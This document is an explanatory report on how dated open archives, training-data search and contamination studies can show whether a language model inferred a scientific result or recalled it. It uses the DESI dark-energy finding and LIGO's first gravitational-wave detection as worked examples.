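# Using open scientific archives to tell what AI models infer from what they remember

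## What separates recall, knowledge and inference

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of documents and can then answer questions about much of what they cover. When it answers a scientific question correctly, the answer alone reveals little about how the model reached it. The model may have repeated a sentence from its training text, applied facts it learned from many documents, or reached a conclusion that no one had written down. Researchers who hope to use models for discovery care mostly about new conclusions, but ordinary test scores count these together with recall. Some fields of science make it possible to separate the two because they keep nearly all their papers or data in an open archive, a public collection with a date on every item. The dates show what people knew at a given time, which limits what a model could have read.

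### One finding and three routes to it

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Its collaboration announced new results and opened its first data release to the public on 19 March 2025, according to *DESI results suggest dark energy may evolve over time* (2025), a notice from the British research funder UKRI. Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up, and the standard model of cosmology treats it as constant. Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *DESI DR2 Results II*, using three years of observations. Combined with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the light left over from the early universe, the data favoured dark energy that changes over time, at 3.1 sigma. (Chance alone would produce a result of 3 sigma or more about 0.3% of the time.) Adding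 data on exploding stars gave figures from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the sample of stars.

Suppose someone asks a language model whether DESI's larger data set strengthened or weakened the case for changing dark energy, and the model correctly answers that it strengthened it. The model's training text may have included the paper or a close equivalent. For example, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory issued a press release that day, reprinted as Fermilab's *New DESI results strengthen hints that dark energy may evolve* (2025), and the headline alone answers the question. A text like this, worded differently from the test item but sufficient to solve it, is called a semantic duplicate.

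The model may instead have inferred the answer. *DESI 2024 VI* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2024) presented the first-year analysis in April 2024, which used less than half the data and already hinted at changing dark energy. If dark energy does evolve, a larger sample could show it more clearly, as *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* (2025) notes. But many 3-sigma results in physics have faded with more data, so a careful reasoner in 2024 would have given a probability rather than a flat answer. The 2024 paper could perhaps have supported a roughly correct forecast, but hardly the figure 3.1. The more detail a correct answer contains, the less likely it is that the model inferred it, while on a question with only two possible answers a guesser will be right half the time.

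The question also has to be about what DESI reported, not what dark energy actually does. In November 2026, *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) still described the result as one that might or might not hold up. The report's content and date are fixed, so an evaluator can grade answers against it whatever cosmologists eventually conclude.

### Training, testing and dates

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes up to trillions of words of text and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). In post-training, developers refine it with example answers and feedback so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Information can enter at either stage, so "training data" here means the text from both.

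The cutoff is the date at which the training data ends. Developers usually report one, but a model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it knows a given source, may be different. Reported cutoffs, if accurate, show which routes to an answer were open to a model. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists October 2023 for DeepSeek-R1, June 2024 for OpenAI's o4-mini and January 2025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With those cutoffs, DeepSeek-R1 could have read neither DESI paper. The other two could have read the 2024 paper but not the 2025 one, so without web access they would have to derive the later result or guess it. A model whose training data runs into 2026 could have used any of the routes, so a correct answer from it is almost no evidence of reasoning.

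A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. It is contaminated when its questions, their answers, or equivalents of them appear in a model's training data. Zhang, Dev and colleagues include exact copies, near-duplicates and derivative content. Whether this overlap is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. A model is expected to have read about the established facts of cosmology before being tested on them, but the same overlap ruins a test of whether it can reach a result by itself. The obvious remedy is a temporal holdout, a test set containing only material first made public after a chosen date. The DESI question belongs in a holdout for any cutoff before March 2025.

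### Counterfactual memorization

All of this leaves "the model memorized it" as a loose phrase. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, gave it an exact meaning by asking how much worse a model would do on an item if that item had been missing from its training data. Their definition is

mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S ]

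Here x is a training document, S is a random subset of the full training collection, and A(S) is the model that the training procedure A produces from S. M is a measure of performance on x, and E is an average over many random subsets and training runs. The formula gives the expected performance on x of models trained with x, minus that of models trained without it.

In an invented example, a researcher trains eight small models on random halves of a physics collection, and four of the halves include the 2025 DESI paper. The measure M is the share of ten questions about the paper that a model answers correctly. The four models trained with the paper score 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9, an average of 0.9. The four trained without it score 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.1, an average of 0.1. The paper's counterfactual memorization is the difference between these averages, 0.8, so success on the questions depends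 almost entirely on training on the paper.

Low values are harder to interpret. The table, also with invented numbers, sets that case beside four others.

| Training document | Score with it | Score without it | Difference | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESI paper, the only account of the result | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | The answer came from this document |
| DESI paper, in a collection with press coverage | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Other documents carry the same answer |
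| Textbook page on cosmic expansion | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 | The facts are common knowledge |
| Solution to an exercise | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 | Models can work it out |
| Garbled data table | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | No model learned it |

Only the exercise involves inference, but its difference is about the same as that of the DESI paper with press coverage. Real measurements are ambiguous in the same way. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. They used the same 400 models to score every document in a collection, so they didn't have to train a new pair for each one. News reports of specific events tended to score fairly high, and text built from templates scored low. Among roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates in the news collection, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose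 (a correlation of −0.39), because a model that wasn't trained on one copy had usually been trained on another. The hardest documents also scored low, because even models trained on them had not learned them.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it could reproduce exactly from the first. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some remained in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others, such as counting sequences, were predictable anyway. When the researchers also deleted approximate matches, the share dropped to about 1%.

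Removing a scientific finding means removing the paper, the press release, the news coverage and every later article that cites the result. Nobody could list everything with confidence, but a cutoff date excludes all of it, provided that nothing leaked beforehand. An open archive's main contribution is to make this removal by date possible.

### Why the score without the item is usually missing

A developer trains a commercial model once, at great expense, on everything it has chosen to include. It doesn't train a second model on the same text without the DESI paper, so an evaluator can measure performance with the paper but has no baseline for comparison. The extra training needed for such baselines adds up quickly even at small scale. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) checked 50 passages by retraining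 without each in turn, which took 50 extra training runs of a 124-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards.

They proposed a substitute that needs only the finished model. It compares how probable a continuation is after its own opening words with how probable it is after openings drawn at random from the training text. A continuation that is likely after almost any opening counts as merely common. On the largest models they tested from two open-weight families, OPT and Llama, 55–90% of the passages that an earlier criterion had labelled memorized were common in this sense. Across the 50 retrained passages, the substitute had a fairly strong correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual measure. But it measures memorization of strings of words, so a model could score as having memorized no passage of the DESI paper and still have learned the result from it.

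The missing score exists for a few models that researchers built for the purpose. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with one or eight billion parameters, identical except that one model's training data included inserted passages, some of them benchmark questions with answers. They randomly chose how many times to insert each question, from zero to 256. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. On questions from the same benchmarks that were not inserted, accuracy rose slightly for two benchmarks, fell for WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, and barely changed for the rest. For WinoGrande, the researchers also changed the format between training and testing, and the models did worse on questions they had seen in the other format than on questions they had never seen. The gains from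 contamination were narrow, but they would have looked like ability to anyone who saw only the scores.

Outside such experiments, an evaluator has to approximate. Date-limited models, trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date, provide the missing score directly, but they have to be trained first. A temporal holdout needs no new model. It compares the same model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, which assumes that the two sets are equally hard.

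### Inference needs memory

Even an ideal test subject must remember some things. To derive the 2025 DESI result, a model must remember the 2024 result, what a cosmological constant is, and how statistical evidence behaves as samples grow. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, and episodic memory, which holds the particulars of single events. They would like models to have semantic memory and avoid episodic memory. This seems too strict for science, since the DESI derivation depends on remembering a particular 2024 paper. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write code, cites research suggesting that memorization may be necessary for effective generalization.

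A correct answer alone does not show which process produced it. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) separates the processes using an artificial language simple enough for exact calculation. The language has 60 words in six categories of ten, and each six-word sentence uses one word from each category. Five categories always appear in the same order, and the sixth comes either first or last. A model that treats all 60 words as equally likely at every position needs 6 × log₂60 ≈ 35.4 bits to encode a sentence. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 1 + 6 × log₂10 ≈ 20.9 bits, a saving of 14.5. Any greater saving must come from having seen the particular sentence. Early in training, the models improved on familiar and unfamiliar sentences together. Later, the two larger models saved more than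 14.5 bits on familiar sentences and got worse on unfamiliar ones.

The same reasoning applies to science, although there is no grammar from which to compute such a limit. The evidence public in 2024 justified some confidence that the DESI signal would grow. A model that states the outcome as certain and adds "3.1 sigma" goes beyond what that evidence could support, and is probably recalling the result.

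The useful question is therefore whether the model's training documents contained the answer. If any document stated it, in any wording, a correct response cannot count as evidence of inference, even if the model did reason its way there. If no document stated the answer but the training documents included the earlier findings it rests on, inference becomes a serious explanation for success, along with luck. If the documents contained neither the answer nor those findings, an evaluator should be suspicious of a correct response, because a lucky guess or an undetected leak is more likely than a brilliant deduction.

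### Two kinds of openness

Checking availability requires two kinds of record that are easily confused. An open archive shows what a field knew and when. Open training data, meaning a model's full training text published so that anyone can search it, shows what that model received. Open weights are different from open training data. DeepSeek and Meta, for example, have let anyone download finished models without publishing the text used to train them.

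| | Open training data | Closed training data |
|---|---|---|
| Open archive | An evaluator can search for the answer and for the findings behind it, and date both | An evaluator can show that the answer was not public before the cutoff, but not what the model read |
| Closed archive | An evaluator can show that the answer is missing from the training text, but not that it was new to the field | An evaluator has only the model's behaviour, or private questions that outsiders cannot check |

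The case for inference is strongest when both the archive and the training data are open. Wei and colleagues write that for the Hubble models "everything the model has seen is known", so an evaluator could search the training data for the 2025 DESI result and the 2024 paper that pointed towards it. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the search has to cover rewordings as well as exact matches. The larger drawback is that fully open models tend to be small. Hubble's biggest training set held 500 billion tokens, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, so a failure to infer may reflect the model's size more than a general limit on what models can infer.

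If a model's training data is open but the archive is closed, as with a drug company's unpublished trials, an evaluator can still establish that the model never received a result. But outsiders can't see the surrounding record, so they can't tell whether a prediction that looks original was already routine knowledge inside the company, or trace which earlier findings would have led to it. If both are closed, the company could test the model by asking it about the company's own secret results. That may be a good test for the company, but others have to trust the company's report of how the model did.

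Most of the strongest models can only be studied with an open archive and closed training data, because most frontier developers do not publish what they train on. Evaluators then rely almost entirely on the archive's dates. These can show that the 2025 DESI result was not yet public when o4-mini's reported training data ended, but not that o4-mini ever received the 2024 paper. For anything older than the cutoff, evaluators test the model's behaviour. One method hides an answer option in a published multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that leading commercial models restore missing options from MMLU, a widely used exam of academic knowledge, far more often than chance would allow. This is good evidence that the models had seen the questions before, though a failure to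 restore an option is much weaker evidence that a model had not.

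## Choosing a field whose published record is complete and dated

Most evaluators have to rely on an archive's dates, so the choice of field matters a great deal. Astronomers have posted most of their papers in one public archive for decades, while a new result in drug chemistry may first appear in a subscription journal or a patent, or may never be published. An evaluator should look at six properties of the record before writing any questions.

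### What to look for

The first criterion is coverage. If many papers are missing from an archive, an evaluator's failure to find a result in the earlier literature is weak evidence that the result was new. High average coverage across a field can hide a gap in one area. *The Rise and Citation Impact of astro-ph in Major Journals* cites a count for one leading astronomy journal. By 2002, authors were posting 95% of its cosmology papers to arXiv, the free server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share papers, usually before a journal publishes them. For its papers on the Sun and planets, the figure was 22%.

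The record also needs a trustworthy first-public date, and an arXiv paper has several dates. Its date stamp records when the author clicked "submit", according to the help page *Submission Version Availability*. Readers see the paper later, because arXiv releases papers in batches on five evenings a week. Under the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted just after 14:00 on a Friday, US Eastern time, appears at 20:00 on Monday, 78 hours later, and moderators may hold it for longer. arXiv assigns the permanent identifier only when the paper appears. The identifier begins with the year and month, and nobody can back-date it. The journal's date often comes months later. Sharma and Desai (2026) collected papers that six astronomy journals published from 2020 to 2023, and many of the preprints dated from before 2020. If an evaluator sorted by journal date, the holdout would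 include papers that a model could already have read. Sorting by date stamp is safer, since a paper stamped after the cutoff can't have been on arXiv before it.

A complete record also includes old versions, because a 2023 paper revised in 2025 may discuss results from 2025. arXiv keeps every public version, even of withdrawn papers, although it lacks many early versions from before November 1997. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted AI papers by first submission date so that a revision could not move an old paper into the test set. They warn that evaluators must check separately which text was available at each cutoff. For example, arXiv lets a mathematician post successive attempts at a famous proof under one identifier, even if the content changes entirely. Pairing the first version's date with the last version's text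 could then date a correct proof years too early.

The fourth property is deposited data. An evaluator can use the data to ask a question whose answer nobody has published, and compute the answer. A paper's text mostly supports questions about what its authors chose to report.

An open archive may let anyone read a paper without letting them reprint it. Wang and Zhang, in *Governing Knowledge Reuse through Research Infrastructure*, found that 92.1% of arXiv submissions in 2019 carried a licence that lets arXiv distribute the paper but gives no reuse rights to anyone else. After arXiv moved a more permissive licence to the top of its menu in November 2020, the share of authors choosing that licence or a similar one rose by 27.8 percentage points, from 5.8% to about a third. Evaluators can still read the other papers and write questions about their findings, but they may need permission from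 each copyright holder to reprint the text in a benchmark, so they often have to share a list of paper identifiers instead.

Finally, the field has to produce enough new findings each month. *Astrophysics Wrapped 2025* (Lewis, Shah and Alfred, 2026) counted 18,660 new astrophysics papers on arXiv in 2025, or 1,555 a month. If one paper in twenty yields a good question, a month supplies about 78 questions, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Three months of papers reduce the margin to about 6 points. A field with ten usable findings a month would need almost two years to reach the same precision, and by then most of the answers would be in newer models' training data.

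### Six fields compared

| Field | Coverage | First-public date | Old versions | Results as data | Reuse | New work each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | About 90% of papers in six main journals are on arXiv | Date stamp, hours or days before release | Kept | Public telescope archives, often after a delay | Depends on the paper | About 1,555 papers |
| Mathematics | Wide on arXiv, with gaps | As for astronomy | Kept, but may hold different proofs | The proof is in the paper; some are also in computer-checkable form | Depends on the paper | Thousands of papers |
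| AI research | Wide on arXiv; companies hold much back | As for astronomy, but blogs and conference sites may come first | Kept | Code and scores, scattered over many sites | Depends on the paper | Over 2,000 papers in machine learning |
| Structural biology | Nearly all published structures; few of industry's private ones | Separate deposit and release dates | Major versions kept | The archive consists of data | Unrestricted | Over 1,000 structures |
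| Materials science | Split between journals, arXiv and databases | Varies by source | Uneven | Large databases, many of computed properties | Mixed; some databases charge | Many papers, often with little data on any one problem |
| Biomedicine | Abstracts nearly complete, full text partial | Journal, preprint and trial-registry dates differ | Kept by preprint servers and trial registries | Much genetic data; patient data restricted | Mixed | Over 100,000 papers |

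By these criteria, structural biology has the best record of the six. Its Protein Data Bank holds the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules, and journals generally require authors to deposit a structure before publishing it. But the archive is mainly useful for questions about molecular shape, and many new proteins resemble old ones, which complicates tests of protein-structure prediction. Mathematics has the advantage, not shown in the table, that anyone can check a proof without knowing when it first appeared. AI research produces enough papers for forecasting benchmarks such as PreScience, but companies don't publish many of the field's most important results.

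Materials science is harder to use. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025) describes it and chemistry as fields that often work with small data sets. Biomedicine produces more papers than the other five fields together, but an evaluator has to search thousands of journals, many behind paywalls, to rule out an earlier report.

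### The case for astronomy

In a paper that followed a March 2025 workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation, Ferguson and colleagues call astronomy "an ideal proving ground" for AI systems that make discoveries on their own. They argue that nearly all its papers are on arXiv and catalogued in NASA's Astrophysics Data System (ADS). A data centre in Strasbourg supplies standardised data from older papers, and observatories release observations that no one has yet written up, so an AI system could do real research without a telescope. Its mistakes would also do little direct harm. The workshop was about discovery, but telling inference from recall also requires a searchable record with open data.

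Sharma and Desai counted 43,581 papers in the six journals, of which 4,174 (9.6%) had no arXiv copy, so "nearly all" is a slight overstatement. The missing share ranged from 0.8% in a journal of cosmology and particle astrophysics to 19.5% in the *Astrophysical Journal Supplement*, which publishes many catalogues and data papers and so is a place an evaluator might look for tables of measurements.

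Evaluators can find papers that never reached arXiv through Science Explorer (SciX), NASA's expansion of ADS. It covers 99% of the refereed astrophysics literature, according to the *Report of the NASA Science Explorer (SciX) Advisory Board* (2025). The astrophysics blogger telescoper, in *Farewell to ADS…* (2026), gave 16 November 2026 as the date of the switch from ADS to SciX. SciX also covers Earth science and other fields, and *Popular space database goes interdisciplinary* (Duncombe, 2026) reports that some users complained about its different default search settings. The same search may now return different papers, so evaluators should save the list of results along with the query.

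The data archives have a longer delay, because observatories commonly give the team behind an observation some months of exclusive use. The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO finished its second observing run on 25 August 2017 and released the data in February 2019, according to LIGO's *The O2 Data Set Is Now Available* (2019). During those eighteen months, only people with inside access could have worked out most of what the data contained.

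*What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that the main limit on discovery in astronomy is the supply of new observations. If so, many of the field's headline results could not have been inferred from the earlier record, however good the reasoning. The paper adds that astronomers still make discoveries in decades-old data from the Hubble Space Telescope. The best questions for an evaluator are of this kind, where the evidence is already public and only the conclusion is missing. Astronomy has a good supply of them, but far fewer than 1,555 a month. Some existing tests draw on the same record, including ReplicationBench, in which AI agents try to reproduce published astrophysics papers.

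### Dating the first gravitational wave

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time, which Einstein predicted a century before anyone detected one. LIGO and Virgo's *Data release for event GW150914* states that LIGO's two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, recorded the first on 14 September 2015 at 09:50:45 UTC. The observing run did not officially begin until 18 September, but GWOSC's *O1 Data Set Technical Details* explains that the detectors had been running well since 12 September in an unofficial early start. An evaluator who took the official start as the earliest possible date for a detection would be four days late.

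News got out quickly. On 25 September the cosmologist Lawrence Krauss tweeted a rumour of a detection, adding "Amazing if true", according to National Geographic's *Gravitational Waves Were the Worst-Kept Secret in Science* (2016). Nature's *Has giant LIGO experiment seen gravitational waves?* (2015) reported that the rumour had already circulated among physicists for at least a week. That article is dated 29 September in one listing and 30 September in the reprint of the story by Castelvecchi (2015).

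The rumour spread widely on 11 January 2016, when physicists posted more gossip online (Scientific American, *Gravitational Wave Rumors in Overdrive*). By the next day, a *Nature* headline mentioned merging black holes (Physics Today, *Physics gossip vs. physics news*, 2016). On 5 February, *Science* reported an email from the physicist Clifford Burgess that gave the black holes' masses as 36 and 29 times that of the Sun. LIGO announced the detection on 11 February, and the preprint, the *Physical Review Letters* article and the data from around the signal came out the same day. Data from the whole run followed in January 2018 (LIGO News, *Data from Advanced LIGO's 1st Observing Run Released*, 2018).

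Today's commercial models have all had the chance to read about this detection, so only date-limited models could take a fair test on it. If there were thirty such models, each trained on everything public up to the end of a different month from August 2015 to January 2018, the number that count as unexposed would depend on which date the evaluator picks.

| Date chosen | What happened | Unexposed models |
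|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2015 | Detectors record the signal | 1 |
| 25 September 2015 | First public rumour | 1 |
| 11–12 January 2016 | Rumours of merging black holes | 5 |
| 5 February 2016 | Report of the email with the masses | 6 |
| 11 February 2016 | Announcement, preprint, journal article, data around the signal | 6 |
| January 2018 | Data from the whole run | 29 |

The preprint's date is too late for the question of whether LIGO had detected a gravitational wave. It would classify six models as unexposed, although five of them could have been trained on Krauss's tweet. The tweet didn't confirm a detection, but it would have justified a higher probability, which an evaluator could mistake for foresight. For a question about the masses, 5 February is the better date, and all six models count as unexposed. The date therefore has to fit the question, since different facts about one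 event can become public months apart.

January 2018 is a useful date for asking which weaker signals the first run contained, though it would make no sense for the detection itself. Nitz (2018) answered that question in November 2018 with the first full catalogue of candidate events from the run, made entirely from public data and open software. The catalogue included a ranked list of candidates too weak to count as detections. Between January and November, anyone could have done the same analysis, but the list was not yet public. An AI agent whose training data ended in that period, given the LIGO data and no later information, would have had to do the analysis itself.

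### What a complete archive leaves out

Even an archive with every paper would lack much of what scientists know. Researchers circulate drafts privately and present results in talks, whose slides or recordings may go online months before the preprint. The LIGO collaboration, which had about a thousand scientists, kept its first detection of gravitational waves officially secret for five months, but rumours spread before the announcement. An archive's date is therefore the latest date on which a result could have become public, and an evaluator should search the web for earlier traces.

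Failures are a more serious omission. Researchers often don't write up experiments that failed or found no effect, and journals are less interested in publishing them. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues measured the effect of this for twelve antidepressants by comparing journal articles with the US drug regulator's files on 74 trials. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulator judged positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Someone reading only the journals would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, but by the regulator's judgments the figure was 38 in 74, or 51%.

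Suppose an evaluator uses those journal articles to test models on whether each drug beat a placebo. A model that always answers yes scores 94% without using any pharmacology. Scoring probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers has a similar problem. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. On the published trials, a forecaster who always gives 94% scores 0.06, and one who always gives 51%, the true rate, scores 0.24. On all 74 trials, using the regulator's verdicts, they score 0.43 and 0.25, so testing on only the published trials ranks the worse forecaster first.

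Forecasts of research directions have a related problem. Li and colleagues count a predicted idea as realised if a later paper matches it, but they call publication a delayed and incomplete record. An idea that laboratories tried and abandoned without publishing therefore gets the same score as one that nobody tried.

Some records include work that failed or was never published. Clinical trial registries list many studies before they begin, so an evaluator can count those that never produced a paper. Biomedicine does better than most fields in this respect. Astronomers often publish non-detections as upper limits, and telescope archives keep observations that led to no article, though a missing article may only mean that the team was slow. Where no such record exists, the best protection is to ask questions whose answers would have been published either way. The DESI collaboration was going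 to report its larger data set whether the evidence for changing dark energy grew stronger or weaker, so a question about that result is little affected by publication bias.

### Archives as training data

Developers can easily collect an archive that evaluators can easily search. arXiv offers bulk access to its papers, which *Reuse Requests* mentions in its advice on harvesting full text. Open training collections such as the Pile and RedPajama include arXiv as a named component. In a presentation to its users, ADS (2025) described site maps that point search engines to about 30 million papers, and other web crawlers can follow such maps too. A restrictive licence is weak evidence that a developer left a paper out, since developers have trained on plenty of copyrighted text.

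An evaluator should assume that a model has read everything in a public archive from before its training cutoff. That assumption is safe when deciding which questions to throw out, but the model may not actually have read the earlier findings it would have to reason from.

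## Finding out what a model has already read

A few developers publish their models' full training text, so an evaluator can search it instead of assuming that the model has read everything public. For all other models, the evaluator has to infer what the model has read from its behaviour, which is much weaker evidence.

### Searching open training data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases its OLMo language models together with everything it trained them on. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, described a tool that finds where phrases in a model's response occur word for word in that text. For the model OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or about 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. It works in five steps:

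1. It finds every maximal matching span, meaning a run of tokens that occurs somewhere in the training text and isn't part of a longer run that also occurs there. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end partway through a word.
2. It keeps the rarest spans. For each span, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the training text, and it keeps the spans with the lowest products. The number it keeps is 5% of the response's length in tokens, so 23 spans for an average response of 458 tokens.
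3. It retrieves up to ten training passages that contain each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and it merges passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and response.

The product in step 2 favours long or unusual spans. Three words that each make up 1% of the text give a product of 10⁻⁶, while three words that each occur once in 100,000 give 10⁻¹⁵, so a common phrase like "that it is" drops out and a technical phrase stays.

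Step 1 uses an index because comparing every span with trillions of tokens would be too slow. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. The tool takes the response from a given token onwards and finds where it would fall in that list. One of the two neighbouring entries must mark the start of the longest match. Finding the spans and retrieving the passages takes about 4.5 seconds per response.

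Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe the core of the system as open source, but Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) report in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* that Ai2 released only a wrapper for the underlying search engine. They rebuilt the matching steps as SimpleTrace, which processes large batches of text. When they tested it on 360 passages from three training collections, it found the exact text every time. Indexing the pretraining data of the newer Olmo 3 took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and produced a 52-terabyte index, so few evaluators will want to build their own.

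### What a match proves

A match proves that the phrase is in the training data, but not that the model learned it there. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the response. In one of their examples, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The tool found one line of OLMo's working in the post-training data, a calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have copied that line, but anyone who knows the formula would write much the same thing. The match also doesn't show that the data contained the competition problem.

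The content of a retrieved document matters more to an evaluator than whether the document caused the response. A question can't test inference if a retrieved document states the answer, but it may still be usable if the document only shares a stock phrase with the response. Someone therefore has to read the retrieved documents, not just count them.

Finding no match proves much less. A model might learn from a press release that the evidence for changing dark energy "has grown" and then answer that the case "got stronger", which shares no long phrase with its source. When Barmina and colleagues prompted models with ordinary sentences, the longest span that each continuation shared with the training data averaged 13–18 tokens, compared with 25–32 when the prompts were the openings of training documents. With ordinary sentences, at most 3 continuations in 10,000 were passages of 50 or more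 tokens that occurred whole in the training data, compared with 14–52 for the document openings. Tracing a model's answers will therefore miss most of what it has read. It is better to search the index directly for the paper's title, its arXiv identifier, its headline figure and a few distinctive sentences.

### Reworded test items in Olmo 3

Even a direct search for exact phrases misses semantic duplicates, which say the same thing in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these in the training data of Olmo 3. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They converted each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compared it with the embeddings of items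 from four benchmarks, none of which tests scientific knowledge. MBPP and CodeForces consist of programming problems, MuSR consists of questions about stories that take several steps of deduction to answer, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles.

Closeness alone doesn't make two problems equivalent, so the researchers used a language model as a judge. For each MBPP and CodeForces item, they drew 100 candidates from the closest 0.1% of each of five training datasets. The judge classified each pair by whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs it accepted. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge identified at least 96% of those labelled equivalent or identical, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task contained the other. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

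Every MBPP item and 75.9% of CodeForces items had at least one semantic duplicate. The CodeForces figure would have been 28.4% if the researchers had checked only the closest match for each item. They consider their figures lower bounds because they searched so little of the pretraining data.

The judge's errors could instead inflate the figures. This hardly matters for MBPP, because the judge accepted about 40% of the sampled pairs, far more than its errors could explain. The CodeForces figure is less reliable. If the judge and the recheck together accepted just 1.4% of non-duplicates, and the errors were independent, about 76% of items would have at least one false match among 100 candidates (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76).

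The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR items. They searched all of the post-training data, so this is good evidence about that data, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the training data. A document that occurs once in the pretraining data has a 1% chance of being in a 1% sample. The chance that at least one copy is in the sample rises to about 10% with 10 copies and 63% with 100. For ZebraLogic, the researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set in Olmo 3's post-training data, and Ai2 has since corrected that data.

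Developers try to remove test items before training, mostly by looking for shared strings of characters or words. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found. The best one, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, looks for shared strings of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. Ai2's filter removed 5.8% and 0.1%, and all the filters together removed only 10.9% and 0.6%.

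### How much reworded items raise scores

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3 further on copies or rewordings of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and, as a control, on a different benchmark meant to need similar skills. As a further check, they trained the model on non-duplicate texts whose embeddings were close to those of the test items.

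| Benchmark | Additional training | Accuracy on the half used (%) | Accuracy on the other half (%) | Accuracy on the control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Rewordings | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Rewordings | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
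| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Rewordings | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The table gives one kind of rewording for each benchmark. On MuSR, rewordings helped about as much as exact copies, and they helped equally on items that the model had not trained on. The researchers call this shallow generalization, because the model improved on the benchmark but not on the control. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the MuSR control, so a small improvement in general reasoning might not have shown up. Some of the gain on MuSR may also come from the worked solutions, since a better model's solutions produced larger gains. On MBPP, rewordings raised the control score too, by 11.7 percentage points, which looks more like real learning. On ZebraLogic, they barely helped,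 and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

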